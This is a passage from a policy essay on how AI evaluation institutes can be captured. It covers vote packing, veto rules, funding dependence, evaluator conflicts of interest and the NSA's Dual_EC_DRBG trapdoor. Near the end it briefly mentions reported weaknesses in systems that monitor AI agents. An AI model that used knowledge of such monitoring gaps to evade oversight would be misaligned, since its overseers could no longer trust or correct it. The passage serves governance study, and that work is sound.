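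Without Allied's 155 recruits, the proposal would have passed by 390 votes to 239. The association had about 31,500 members, but only 784, or 2.5%, voted. The 230 recruits were 29% of those voters, so a one-third cap would not have stopped them. They won because they all voted the same way and about 97% of members did not vote. The steel companies spent a little over $100,000 on them, or roughly $435 a vote, according to Casebriefs' *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*, a summary for law students.

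Carlon appealed to the association's board, which replied that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not broken them. Carlon then sued Allied under antitrust law. A jury found that Allied had "subverted" the association's process and awarded $3.8 million, which the law triples. The trial judge overturned the verdict because he thought the association resembled a legislature, and antitrust law does not punish companies for lobbying legislators. The appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court upheld its decision seven to two in June 1988. Companies may argue their case to a private standards body with accurate evidence, but they risk liability if they stack its vote with people who share their interest in keeping out a competitor.

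The steel companies may have been right about the tubing. There was some scientific evidence that the plastic was dangerous in a fire, and when the association admitted it to the 1984 code, it limited the product to buildings of up to three storeys. Allied's lawyer also pointed out the jury's finding that Carlon had a full and effective appeal after the vote. A packed vote can produce a defensible result, but nobody can tell from the result whether the evidence or the recruiting decided it.

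An AI institute that lets companies join as members, as South Korea's does, would be open to the same tactic if a members' meeting could overrule its experts. Carlon could sue because it had lost sales, and it could show a jury three years of those losses. If a company packed a meeting to bury a report on the dangers of its own AI model, the public would be harmed, but it might have no remedy under antitrust law, which exists to protect competition.

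### Three chambers with equal votes

The Forest Stewardship Council has a stronger defence against packing. Environmental groups, timber companies and community organisations founded it in 1993, a year after governments failed to agree on a forest treaty in Rio de Janeiro. It sets standards for responsible forestry and lets companies that meet them put its label on wood and paper.

At first the council gave business interests only a quarter of the votes. Since 1996 it has had environmental, social and economic chambers, each with a third of the votes. Within each chamber, the votes are split equally between members from richer countries and members from poorer ones, and organisations have far more weight than individuals. A proposal at the general assembly needs a majority in every chamber to pass.

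If timber companies paid for 230 people to join, the economic chamber would still have only a third of the votes, and individual recruits would have little influence even within it. Companies cannot choose to sit in the environmental chamber. The steel companies' method would therefore fail, although companies could still try to sway the groups already in the other chambers.

Because each chamber can veto a proposal, the three also have equal power, ⅓ each, however many members they have. But the vetoes slow decisions. In 2014 the assembly voted to protect most of the world's remaining "intact forest landscapes" (large areas with little sign of human activity) where companies log under the council's label. Members then argued for years about how much logging the vote still allowed and returned to the question at the assemblies of 2017 and 2022.

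Researchers have generally judged the council's governance more favourably than its results. Moog, Spicer and Böhm (2015), in *The Politics of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, studied its first two decades and concluded that it had got different sectors to set forestry standards together but had not transformed commercial forestry or stopped tropical deforestation. They attributed these failures to market forces and to the gap in resources between campaign groups and companies. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018), in *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?*, compared certified and uncertified forests in Mexico and found no evidence that certification had reduced forest loss. Greenpeace International, one of the early members, left in 2018 because it thought the council no longer protected forests reliably.

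Timber companies can leave the council, which gives them an advantage that equal votes could not remove. Forest owners in Europe set up a rival label in 1999, now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, and it covers a larger area than the council's. An environmental group that insists on a strict rule has to consider whether companies will switch labels. The economic chamber can therefore get concessions that it could not win with its third of the votes alone. AI companies would have a similar advantage on the board of an institute that needs their permission to test their models.

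### Two halves and a group of independents

The World Anti-Doping Agency, founded in 1999, writes the rules against doping in sport and checks that countries and sports federations follow them. Its founders divided control equally between governments and the Olympic movement, which also share its costs equally. If each half votes as a bloc, neither can decide anything alone, and each has a power index of ½.

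The greater danger in this case was that the sports and government halves would agree too easily, rather than block each other. Sports officials want full stadiums and famous athletes, and governments want medals and successful Games, so both may prefer to settle a scandal quickly. In September 2018 the World Anti-Doping Agency's executive committee voted nine to two, with one abstention, to reinstate Russia's anti-doping agency, which it had suspended over state-backed doping. Russia had not met two of the original conditions, and the committee had accepted softer versions of them.

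The two opponents, from Norway and New Zealand, both came from the government half, so the halves evidently did not vote as blocs. There was more disagreement within the government half than along the formal division between the halves. Defenders of the decision can point out that it gave the agency access to data from a Moscow laboratory, which led to sanctions against more than 100 athletes. But Russian officials had tampered with some of the data, and in December 2019 the committee unanimously imposed new penalties on Russia.

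By then the agency had begun to add people from outside both halves. Its president and vice-president must now be independent of governments and sports bodies. They sit on the executive committee with four other independent members and five representatives from each half. If each group of five voted as a bloc, the six independents voted individually and a decision needed nine of the 16 votes, each bloc would have an index of 2/7, or 29%. The independents would share the remaining 43%, slightly more than their 38% of the seats. Neither half would have a veto any longer, though together they could outvote all the independents.

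Independent members have a numerical advantage, but governments and sports bodies still control the larger foundation board that appoints them. An independent who wants another term has some reason not to annoy either side. The reform also left athletes, who must follow the rules, with much less say than the organisations that run their sports.

In a 2020 report to Congress, the White House Office of National Drug Control Policy, which handles the American contribution to the World Anti-Doping Agency, argued that the agency was too close to the sports bodies it supervised and needed more independent members and athletes. The agency rejected much of the report. The office had an interest of its own, since it wanted more influence in return for American money, but many athletes and national anti-doping bodies made the same complaint about independence.

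The quarrel grew worse in April 2024, when journalists reported that 23 Chinese swimmers had tested positive for a banned heart drug in 2021. Chinese authorities had blamed contamination in a hotel kitchen and cleared the swimmers, and the World Anti-Doping Agency had not appealed. The agency asked Eric Cottier, a former Swiss prosecutor, to review the case. He concluded that the agency had shown no bias towards China and that its decision not to appeal was reasonable. American critics replied that the agency had chosen its own reviewer and limited what he could examine.

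The United States then withheld its 2024 contribution, about $3.6 million, to press for reform. Under the agency's rules, a country that has not paid may not have a representative on the executive committee, so the American member lost his seat and his vote. The rule stops a government from voting while it withholds funds, but it also removed one of the agency's strongest critics from the committee.

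The council's chambers make it very hard for the timber industry to pass a rule that others oppose. The anti-doping agency's equal split between governments and sports bodies gave no protection against decisions that suited both, because nobody else had a vote. An AI institute's board would have the same weakness if it were divided equally between a ministry and AI companies. Giving a third constituency a veto would correct this, but the board might then agree on very little.

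### The price of vetoes

Suppose three groups govern a testing institute, and each independently has a 30% chance of objecting to publishing any given finding. If all three must consent, the chance of publication is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%. About two-thirds of findings would go unpublished, even though each group supports publication 70% of the time.

| Rule for publishing a finding | Share published |
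|---|---|
| One group decides | 70.0% |
| Two groups must both consent | 49.0% |
| Three groups must all consent | 34.3% |
| Two of three groups must consent | 78.4% |
| The institute publishes unless all three object | 97.3% |

Real objections would often coincide, which would let more findings through. If the three groups all objected to the same 30% of findings, the other 70% would appear even if all three had to consent. But the groups would probably object to some kinds of findings more than others. Suppose that half of all findings are worrying and half reassuring, and that each group objects to worrying ones with probability 0.6 and to reassuring ones with probability 0.1. If all three must consent, 6.4% of the worrying findings and 72.9% of the reassuring ones appear. About 92% of the published findings would then be reassuring.

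Vetoes have already stalled public bodies whose work is much less technical. The US Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. Most of its important decisions need four votes. The balance rule has kept either party from using the commission against the other, but when the members split three to three, the commission usually takes no action, which benefits the accused. Vacancies make this worse, because such decisions also require a quorum of four members. The commission lacked a quorum from September 2019 until December 2020, after the presidential election, except for about a month in the middle of 2020. It lost its quorum again in the spring of 2025, when departures left only three members.

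The best evidence on how money affects agreement comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may take part. The chairs of each working group decide, without a formal vote, whether its members have reached "rough consensus", which means that a few people may still disagree but the group has dealt with their objections. A determined minority can delay consensus for a long time.

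In the early 1990s most participants were academics and engineers with little money at stake. Companies then began to build products on the task force's standards, and a company whose own technology became the standard could gain an advantage over its rivals. Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) examines whether this commercialisation explains why the time the task force took to bring a standard from first draft to approval roughly doubled between 1993 and 2003.

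Simcoe, an economist, begins with a bargaining model in which members share an interest in having a standard but disagree about which one. An example shows why higher stakes cause delay. Suppose that accepting a rival's design would cost a company $12 million, and that each month without a standard costs it $1 million. Holding out for another month makes sense if the company thinks there is more than a one in 12 chance that its rival will give in that month. If accepting the rival's design cost only $2 million, the chance would have to be more than one in two.

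To test the idea, Simcoe used the working groups' email records to measure how many participants came from companies. He called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio, suits being business people and beards engineers. He then compared documents that became standards with those the task force published only for information. Both kinds went through the same organisation and dealt with similar technology, but companies had much less reason to fight over documents that nobody had to follow. If the technology had simply become more complicated, both should have slowed down.

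The rapid commercialisation of the internet had created conflicts over who would gain from a standard, and he found that the slowdown could be linked to these conflicts. The comparison is stronger evidence for this than the trend alone, but it cannot rule out every other cause. For instance, companies may have sent more people to the working groups that faced the hardest problems. Some of the extra time may also have produced better standards.

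The delay could well be worse in an AI institute. Nearly all companies that argue about an internet standard want one, so they lose something by waiting. A company whose model has failed a safety test may gain as much from a board deadlocked over the wording of the report as from winning the vote, particularly if it plans to replace the model soon.

A board can limit this by allowing vetoes only where doing nothing is fairly harmless. It could allow them on changes to its founding rules, for example, because the old rules stay in force until everyone agrees on new ones. For test results, it could set a deadline after which the institute publishes unless two of the three groups have objected with reasons. Under the assumptions in the table, 78.4% of findings would then be published. Some objections would be justified, such as those to a report that explains how to carry out an attack, and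 a rule that makes withholding harder will sometimes let such a report through.

Choosing a director is harder, because the institute needs one even if the board cannot agree. The rules should specify who appoints an acting director in that case. If a minister does, the ministry's representatives have a reason to reject every candidate the other groups propose, and the state can then run the institute through a series of acting directors without winning a vote.

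## Who pays

A funder can influence a technical body without a board seat or any other formal say in its decisions. For an AI institute, the funder might be a ministry, a foundation, or the companies whose models the institute tests.

### How a funder can steer a body it does not control

A large grant gives the donor influence because the recipient would struggle to replace it. Having several funders helps only if they do not all dislike the same findings. Suppose an institute with a $10 million budget is about to publish a harsh report on one company's AI model, and any funder the report offends becomes 30 percentage points more likely to stop paying. If that company provides the whole budget, the expected loss is $3 million. If five competing companies pay $2 million each and only the one in the report takes offence, the expected loss falls to $600,000. But a harsh report on one model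 could lead to stricter rules for everyone, so all five might take offence, and the expected loss would then be $3 million again.

The timing of renewals also matters, because a funder who can refuse next year's grant can influence an institute without making a threat, just as someone who can dismiss its director can. The United States made such a threat openly when it withheld its contribution to the World Anti-Doping Agency. People who pay NIC.br for Brazilian domain names could hardly do the same, because NIC.br doesn't depend on any single fee.

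Funders can also earmark money for particular work. If a ministry pays for tests of cyberattacks but not of bias, its institute's reports may all be accurate, but the public will learn nothing from them about bias. This kind of influence is hard to detect because nobody has suppressed a finding.

An evaluator that sells its services also has to win its next contract. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares AI evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and those securities collapsed with the housing market. AI companies that commission evaluations can shop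 around in the same way.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, gets repeat business from AI companies. Its *Support Us* page lists three pieces of work each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind since 2024, including the development of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, for OpenAI. Repeat business does not show that Epoch AI's results are biased. But its FrontierMath contract kept it from disclosing OpenAI's support until about the time the company announced a model that did well on the test. One of Epoch AI's leaders later said that it should have pushed harder for permission to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems about that support.

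Each state institute depends on one government for its money, rather than on sales. The British institute had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American centre in the 2026 financial year, roughly what the centre had in 2024. A government can weaken an institute by keeping its budget small, since testers who cannot afford enough staff or computing power have to rely more on AI companies for help.

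Private evaluators can now raise more money than the American centre receives. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI systems, received commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. That is about seven times the centre's annual budget, although METR's donors may pay over several years.

### Two opponents who share the bill

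The Health Effects Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Boston, has taken money from both a regulator and the industry it regulates since 1980. In 1977, the Clean Air Act began to require vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. According to the institute's *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions*, the companies got on badly with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the result was "dueling, defensive science". The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives decided to set up a body whose research both sides could trust.

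It works as follows:

1. The EPA provides half of the core budget, as EPA's *Grantee Research Project Results* confirms, and vehicle makers provide the other half.
2. A board independent of both sponsors oversees the institute. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, who had investigated President Nixon as the Watergate special prosecutor.
3. A research committee and the institute's staff draw up a five-year plan after hearing from the sponsors and others. The committee then selects studies and oversees them.
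4. A separate review committee evaluates the results. MDWiki's *Health Effects Institute* notes that this committee has no role in selecting or overseeing the studies.
5. The institute publishes all the results along with its own commentaries.

The sponsors can therefore suggest questions, but they do not choose the researchers or edit the answers. The second committee is there because people who have chosen and supervised a study have a reason to think well of it.

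Equal funding protects the institute because a result skewed to please one sponsor would probably anger the other, though either sponsor could still halve the core budget by leaving. The protection works only while the two want different things. An EPA whose leaders want looser emission rules might be as happy as the car makers to see less research on the harm from emissions.

In the institute's early years, EPA and industry officials both found its work credible and objective, according to *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The EPA and 24 manufacturers funded the institute at the time, so the agency got $2 of research for each federal dollar. The EPA considered at least 44% of the research highly relevant to current policy questions. That may be a reasonable share for a body that also has to serve an industry, but a regulator with its own laboratory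 could have aimed for more.

The Health Effects Institute faced a harder test in the late 1990s, when Harvard asked it to arrange an independent reanalysis of a study of air pollution and death rates. The study, published in 1993, had followed more than 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other differences, it found that the death rate in the most polluted city was 26% higher than in the least polluted. The EPA relied on this study and a larger one when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it asked for the reanalysis instead.

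The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician at the University of Ottawa, and appointed a panel of experts to oversee it. The team checked the data against the original records and repeated Harvard's calculations. Then it tried other statistical models and looked for other explanations of the deaths. In 2000 it reported a difference of 28% between the two cities, almost the same as Harvard's. But it also found that the association was stronger among people with less education. In the larger study, which the team also reanalysed, sulphur dioxide was associated with deaths as well.

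The opposing parties accepted this result only in part. It largely settled whether Harvard had made serious errors, and vehicle makers kept funding the institute after it confirmed a finding that supported stricter rules. But fine particles also come from power stations and factories, whose owners had no comparable share in the institute. In 2013 a House of Representatives committee subpoenaed the data behind the two studies. In January 2021 the EPA itself issued a rule that would have given less weight to studies whose data were not available, but a court threw it out within weeks. Paying for an institute may give sponsors a reason to accept its results, but it does not commit anyone else to accepting them.

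The institute's federal money seems to have shrunk since then. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2014) describes a grant of $25 million for 2010 to 2015, or about $5 million a year. In the year to June 2025, the institute spent $1.9 million under the EPA's main research programme, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 379806*. One year's spending is not directly comparable with the average of a five-year grant, but the gap is large. In July 2025 the EPA announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, which ran that programme.

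The partnership has not ended, however. HigherGov, which tracks federal awards, lists EPA funding towards the Health Effects Institute's plan for 2025 to 2030. In *Expanding Our Vision for a Healthier Environment* (2025), the institute thanks sponsors in both government and industry for their "sustained support". In November 2026 it was still hiring and had just named a new group of research fellows. But if the EPA now pays much less than it did, the two halves will no longer be equal unless the car makers also pay less.

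### Ties to one company and ties to its rivals

Drug companies competing for the same market might also cancel out each other's influence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve new drugs. Some of these experts have financial ties to the company that makes the drug, to its competitors, or to both.

In a 2014 study, the health economist Genevieve Pham-Kanter compared how members with different ties voted. Her data covered 1,379 members who attended 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011 and cast 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions. The table shows her estimates, and the last column converts them into probabilities for a question on which a member with no ties would be equally likely to vote either way.

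| Member's financial ties | Odds of a vote for the sponsor, relative to members with no ties | Chance of a vote for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 50% |
| To the sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| A place on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

Members with ties only to the sponsor were significantly more likely to favour it (p = 0.03). Pham-Kanter found no significant difference between members who also had ties to competitors and members with no ties (p = 0.48). One explanation is that an expert who works for several rivals can risk disappointing any one of them. Experts in demand across an industry may also care more about their reputation for good judgement.

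The study does not show that ties to competitors remove the bias, because a p-value of 0.48 implies a 95% confidence interval for the mixed group of roughly 0.77 to 1.75, which includes the 1.49 found for members with exclusive ties. It also does not show that votes for the sponsor were wrong. Nor does it show that money caused them, because a company may hire experts who already like its drug. This last doubt applies most to the advisory board figure, since companies have good reason to appoint supporters to those boards.

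The study also concerns a situation in which one company's gain is often another's loss, so a rival might be pleased to see a committee reject a competing drug. Similarly, an evaluator that took equal amounts from several competing AI companies might have little reason to favour one over another. But the companies may all want easy tests and lenient standards, and spreading the funding among them would not address that. The Health Effects Institute's arrangement is better suited to this problem because its sponsors include both a regulator and the companies it regulates, rather than only competing companies.

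### Separating the payer from the evaluator

Evaluators themselves see a problem with how companies pay for tests. Staff from METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, which all evaluate AI systems, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026). The paper calls for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period when people move between auditors and those companies.

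The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. Companies would pay for audits without choosing their auditors, so an auditor would gain nothing by pleasing a particular client. But the fee would be opt-in, so companies that expected a bad result could stay out. If enough of them threatened to do so, the clearinghouse would have a reason to make its audits lenient.

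The clearinghouse would also be vulnerable to the kind of political control seen at the American AI centre. The federation's own memo warns that the Supreme Court has newly limited the independence of federal agencies, in cases including *Slaughter*. The federation expects private auditors to do the technical work that independent agencies might once have done, but the auditors would still depend on a federal body for accreditation.

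Kalkar and colleagues want the payments to be compulsory. In their design, a public authority or a private standards body would license independent verification organizations, and a separately governed fund would collect fees from AI companies on a sliding scale. An allocation committee would choose among bids from qualified organizations. A company could object to its assigned evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a gap in qualifications, but could not pick the replacement. The fund would pay for completed stages of work, and nobody would earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. It would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block those tests.

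Existing state laws do much less. In September 2026 California passed SB 813, which lets organizations apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as independent verification organizations. They must show expertise, independence and documented methods, and must be designated by 2028. But as Kalkar and colleagues point out, no AI company has to use them. The state can screen out evaluators that have no expertise or have obvious conflicts of interest, but a company can still choose the most lenient of those that qualify. The law's value will depend partly on how readily the state revokes designations.

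Illinois has gone further in one respect by requiring large developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028. Unless a neutral party assigns the auditors, such a requirement could make shopping around more common, since every large developer would need an auditor.

Compulsory fees have their own weaknesses. American drug companies have paid the FDA to review their products since 1992, and Kalkar and colleagues cite this as a model. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the agency first negotiates with the industry over what the money should achieve, including target dates for decisions. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, one of the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before these deadlines later had more safety problems than others, although FDA staff disputed some of the data. No single company could withhold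 its fee, but the industry as a whole may still have influenced how the agency worked.

Another proposed model, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors of American companies and is funded by compulsory fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its budget and appoints its members. In June 2021 the commission removed the board's chair and announced it would seek candidates for all five seats. Compulsory fees can therefore free a body from depending on any one company's goodwill but leave it fully exposed to pressure from the state.

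An endowment could in principle protect a body from both. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, proposes a research institution with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of about $12 million a year. A donor would give the money irrevocably and have no further connection with the research. Wallsten, an economist at the Technology Policy Institute, argues that bodies housed in government are politically fragile, those in universities are exposed to internal politics, and those funded by industry drift towards consensus. He would also put the institution far from any political capital.

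The difficulty with an endowment is how large it must be. At a payout of 4% a year, it would take about $300 million to support Wallsten's institution, which would study incentives and institutions and would not need access to AI models. Matching the British institute's £66 million a year would take £1.65 billion. Irrevocable gifts that are meant to run out cost less, but they leave an institute dependent on funders for renewal. Meta put $130 million, meant to last six years, into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content moderation decisions. The board still needs occasional top-ups from Meta to continue.

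An endowed body also has less reason to listen to anyone outside it. No legislature could cut its budget if its work became poor or irrelevant. The donor may choose the first trustees, who could then appoint successors like themselves for decades, and the most likely donors to an AI institute include people who made their fortunes from AI.

| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Main remaining weakness |
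|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse (Federation of American Scientists) | AI companies that opt in | The clearinghouse | Companies can stay out, and a government can control the clearinghouse |
| Compulsory fund (Kalkar and colleagues) | AI companies, by law | An independent allocation committee | The body that oversees the fund may itself come under someone's control |
| Licensing under SB 813 | Probably the company, if it wants an evaluation | Probably the company | Companies can shop around or do nothing |
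| Endowment (Wallsten) | A donor, once | The institution works for itself | High cost and little accountability |
| Mixed board of state, industry and civil society | Depends on its rules | The board | Members may pay for the body as well as govern it |

A mixed board admits companies and relies on its other members to restrain them, while the compulsory fund designed by Kalkar and colleagues would give neither companies nor evaluators any role in its governance. Excluding companies is safer for decisions about who tests a model and how much to pay, because state and civil society members don't have to resist a company in every vote. A board that includes industry is more useful for discussing what to study, since companies know things about their products that outsiders do not. The Health Effects Institute uses roughly this division, with sponsors advising on the research plan but taking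 no part in reviewing results.

An institute's designer would have to settle appointments and funding together, because neither a balanced board nor secure funding is enough alone. A ministry that can refuse the budget every year has more power than its votes on the board suggest. And if a minister can dismiss the director, an institute with secure funding is still no better protected than the American vaccine committee was.

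Researchers could simulate some of these arrangements before anyone sets them up. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers. Language models can play the institutions and decide each month how to spend money or whether to intervene, while fixed rules govern the market. The published case study varies whether the evaluator keeps its tests secret, but not who pays the evaluator. Secrecy narrowed the gap between test scores and consumers' experience on most tests but widened it on a few.

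The same method could compare an evaluator that depends on one developer for funding with one funded by a levy. This would still be a simulation, and Dave and colleagues describe theirs as a way to generate hypotheses, not to predict what real institutions will do. If the developer-funded evaluator gave higher scores, that result might also follow directly from the designers' assumptions.

### The dispute over evaluators' donors and friends

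Many leading AI evaluators are non-profits funded partly or wholly by donations. This lets them avoid taking money from the companies they test, but critics doubt that it makes them independent.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman makes the most detailed case in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), which examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR and Transluce. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also give to charities that support the evaluators, while staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of these charities belong to the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long paid for work on the dangers of AI. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if a similar network of charities paid for the inspectors of BP and Shell.

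Evaluators' rules about money vary a good deal. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These donations were unrestricted. Transluce took nothing directly from the companies and had done no paid evaluations by November 2026. It refuses money that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits. It also recuses anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, from testing that developer's systems.

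These rules deal with instructions from donors better than with dependence on them. Transluce holds no shares in AI developers, but employees of a successful AI company are likely to have much of their wealth in its shares. A report that badly damaged Anthropic could therefore reduce what the donors behind nearly a third of Transluce's funding could afford to give the next year, even if none of them complained. Disclosing the exact figure is still useful, because readers can take the 32% into account when reading a Transluce report on Anthropic.

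METR has a stricter rule. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. Its supporters include foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the British AI Security Institute. Its policy was once looser. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, other than senior decision-makers, provided these donations made up less than half of its funding. METR still uses a large amount of free access to the companies' models, which it would otherwise have to pay for or do without.

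Personal ties are harder to ban than donations. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, partly because METR itself says that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts staff from those companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable relationships could not audit a client, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

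*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation had finished. Companies and safety officials also told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from leading AI companies are well suited to judging what models can do.

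Some of the people involved replied to Bak-Coleman by sending him the forum's standard for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard includes a question about whether evaluators currently work for the company or its direct competitors, but none about whether they recently did or are about to. In one assessment of Anthropic, a team member who was discussing a job with the company correctly answered "No" to that question. METR had disclosed the discussions in its published report, which is how Bak-Coleman could cite them. The disclosure counts in favour of METR's openness, but it did not remove the conflict.

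He raises a similar problem about competitors. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The standard would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not rule out the arrangement. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A member with ties to a competing company may join the discussion but not vote on the relevant recommendations.

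The critics suspect opposite biases. An evaluator committed to effective altruism might exaggerate the dangers of AI, while one with friends at Anthropic might play them down. We can't tell from the donations or friendships which has happened, if either has. METR's published work is some evidence against simple loyalty to the companies. In 2026 it reported new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. In October it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low, but called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A more distant evaluator might still have reached a harsher conclusion.

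METR's policy sets a sensible test for conflicts of interest, based on whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would have materially less trust in the assessment. Bak-Coleman quotes this test against METR, which currently applies it to itself. An allocation committee like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose could apply it instead, and could also require a waiting period after someone leaves an AI company. *PNAS* asks authors to disclose interests from the previous 48 months. A ban of the same length on evaluating a former employer would remove many conflicts, but it would also exclude some of the people who best understand how the company builds its models.

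## Expertise and attendance

Many technical committees are open to anyone, but few people can attend every meeting or understand everything on the agenda. A party that supplies most of the experts can often get its way without any special rights. It usually provides the first draft, because it already has one, and everyone else then argues over changes to its text. It can answer objections in terms that nobody else can check. Its people will still be attending months later, when the objectors have gone back to their other work. Many committees decide by consensus and take silence as agreement, so such a party does not need to pack a meeting with voters, as the steel companies did.

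If a draft standard has 200 clauses and a campaign group has time to study 20 of them, the drafters decide the other 180, even when the group wins every argument it starts.

### How NIST came to rely on the NSA

NIST, the agency that houses the American AI centre, also writes cryptographic standards that companies use worldwide. The law requires it to consult the National Security Agency (NSA), which has much more expertise in the subject. But the NSA intercepts communications, so it benefits when a standard has weaknesses that nobody else knows about.

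In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating the random numbers from which computers make secret keys. The NSA had contributed one called Dual_EC_DRBG. It relies on two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be multiplied by whole numbers. At each step the generator multiplies both points by a secret number s. It uses sQ to produce its output and sP to produce its next secret number.

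Normally nobody can work back from the output to s. But if whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ, they can multiply sQ by d to get sP, because d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP. This reveals the next secret number and therefore all the generator's later output. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, but that leaves at most 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can try quickly.

The NSA had supplied P and Q. Researchers pointed out in 2005 that such a trapdoor was possible, and in 2006 others showed that the output was not quite random. NIST could have fixed the second problem by dropping more bits, which would also have made the trapdoor impractical to use. The NSA told NIST that the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this. NIST did add a procedure for generating new points, but it recommended the NSA's points and required them in products that sought its validation. It made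 no larger changes partly because the Defense Department was already using the original version.

In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. Within days NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG, and it later asked its outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, for a review. The committee's report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), includes separate assessments by a panel of seven experts.

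One of the seven, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor, but he believed that NIST had acted in good faith. Its staff were short of time and none had expertise in elliptic curves, so they concentrated on other parts of the standard and deferred to the NSA on this one. A NIST employee told the panel that the agency had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to include a method that could have one.

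NIST couldn't ignore the NSA, whose advice had sometimes been very good, but it didn't have enough experts of its own to tell good advice from bad. In the 1970s the NSA changed the design of an earlier American cipher, and outside researchers later realised that the changes protected it against an attack they hadn't known about at the time. But the NSA also argued for shortening the cipher's key from 64 bits to 56, which made it 256 times easier to try every possible key. Felten knew of no technical reason for the shorter key.

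An equal number of seats would not have solved this problem, because formal rights are of little use to an agency that cannot see what is wrong with a proposal. The two agencies had run a joint working group on such matters since 1989, and each chose half of its members. The original agreement also let either agency hold up a decision and refer it to cabinet secretaries or the president.

If the NSA did plant a trapdoor, it deliberately used a public standard for its own purposes. That would not show that it had captured NIST, because it concerns one method in one standard. The panel also did not see all the evidence, partly because the NSA was reviewing its own messages to NIST before their release.

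NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, make more use of outside experts and choose standards through open competitions where appropriate. It wanted NIST to be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. It also told NIST's managers to seek changes to the requirement to consult the NSA wherever that requirement interfered with independent work. NIST (2015) reported that it had changed its processes and investments in response, and removed Dual_EC_DRBG from the standard that June.

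### Suspicion of an older standard

The NSA's role also cast doubt on some older curves that were probably sound. In 2000 NIST recommended 15 elliptic curves for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. The NSA had generated most of the curves from starting numbers called seeds, without explaining where the seeds came from. Felten described how, if one curve in a million had a weakness only the NSA knew about, the agency could have tried about a million seeds until it found one that produced a weak curve.

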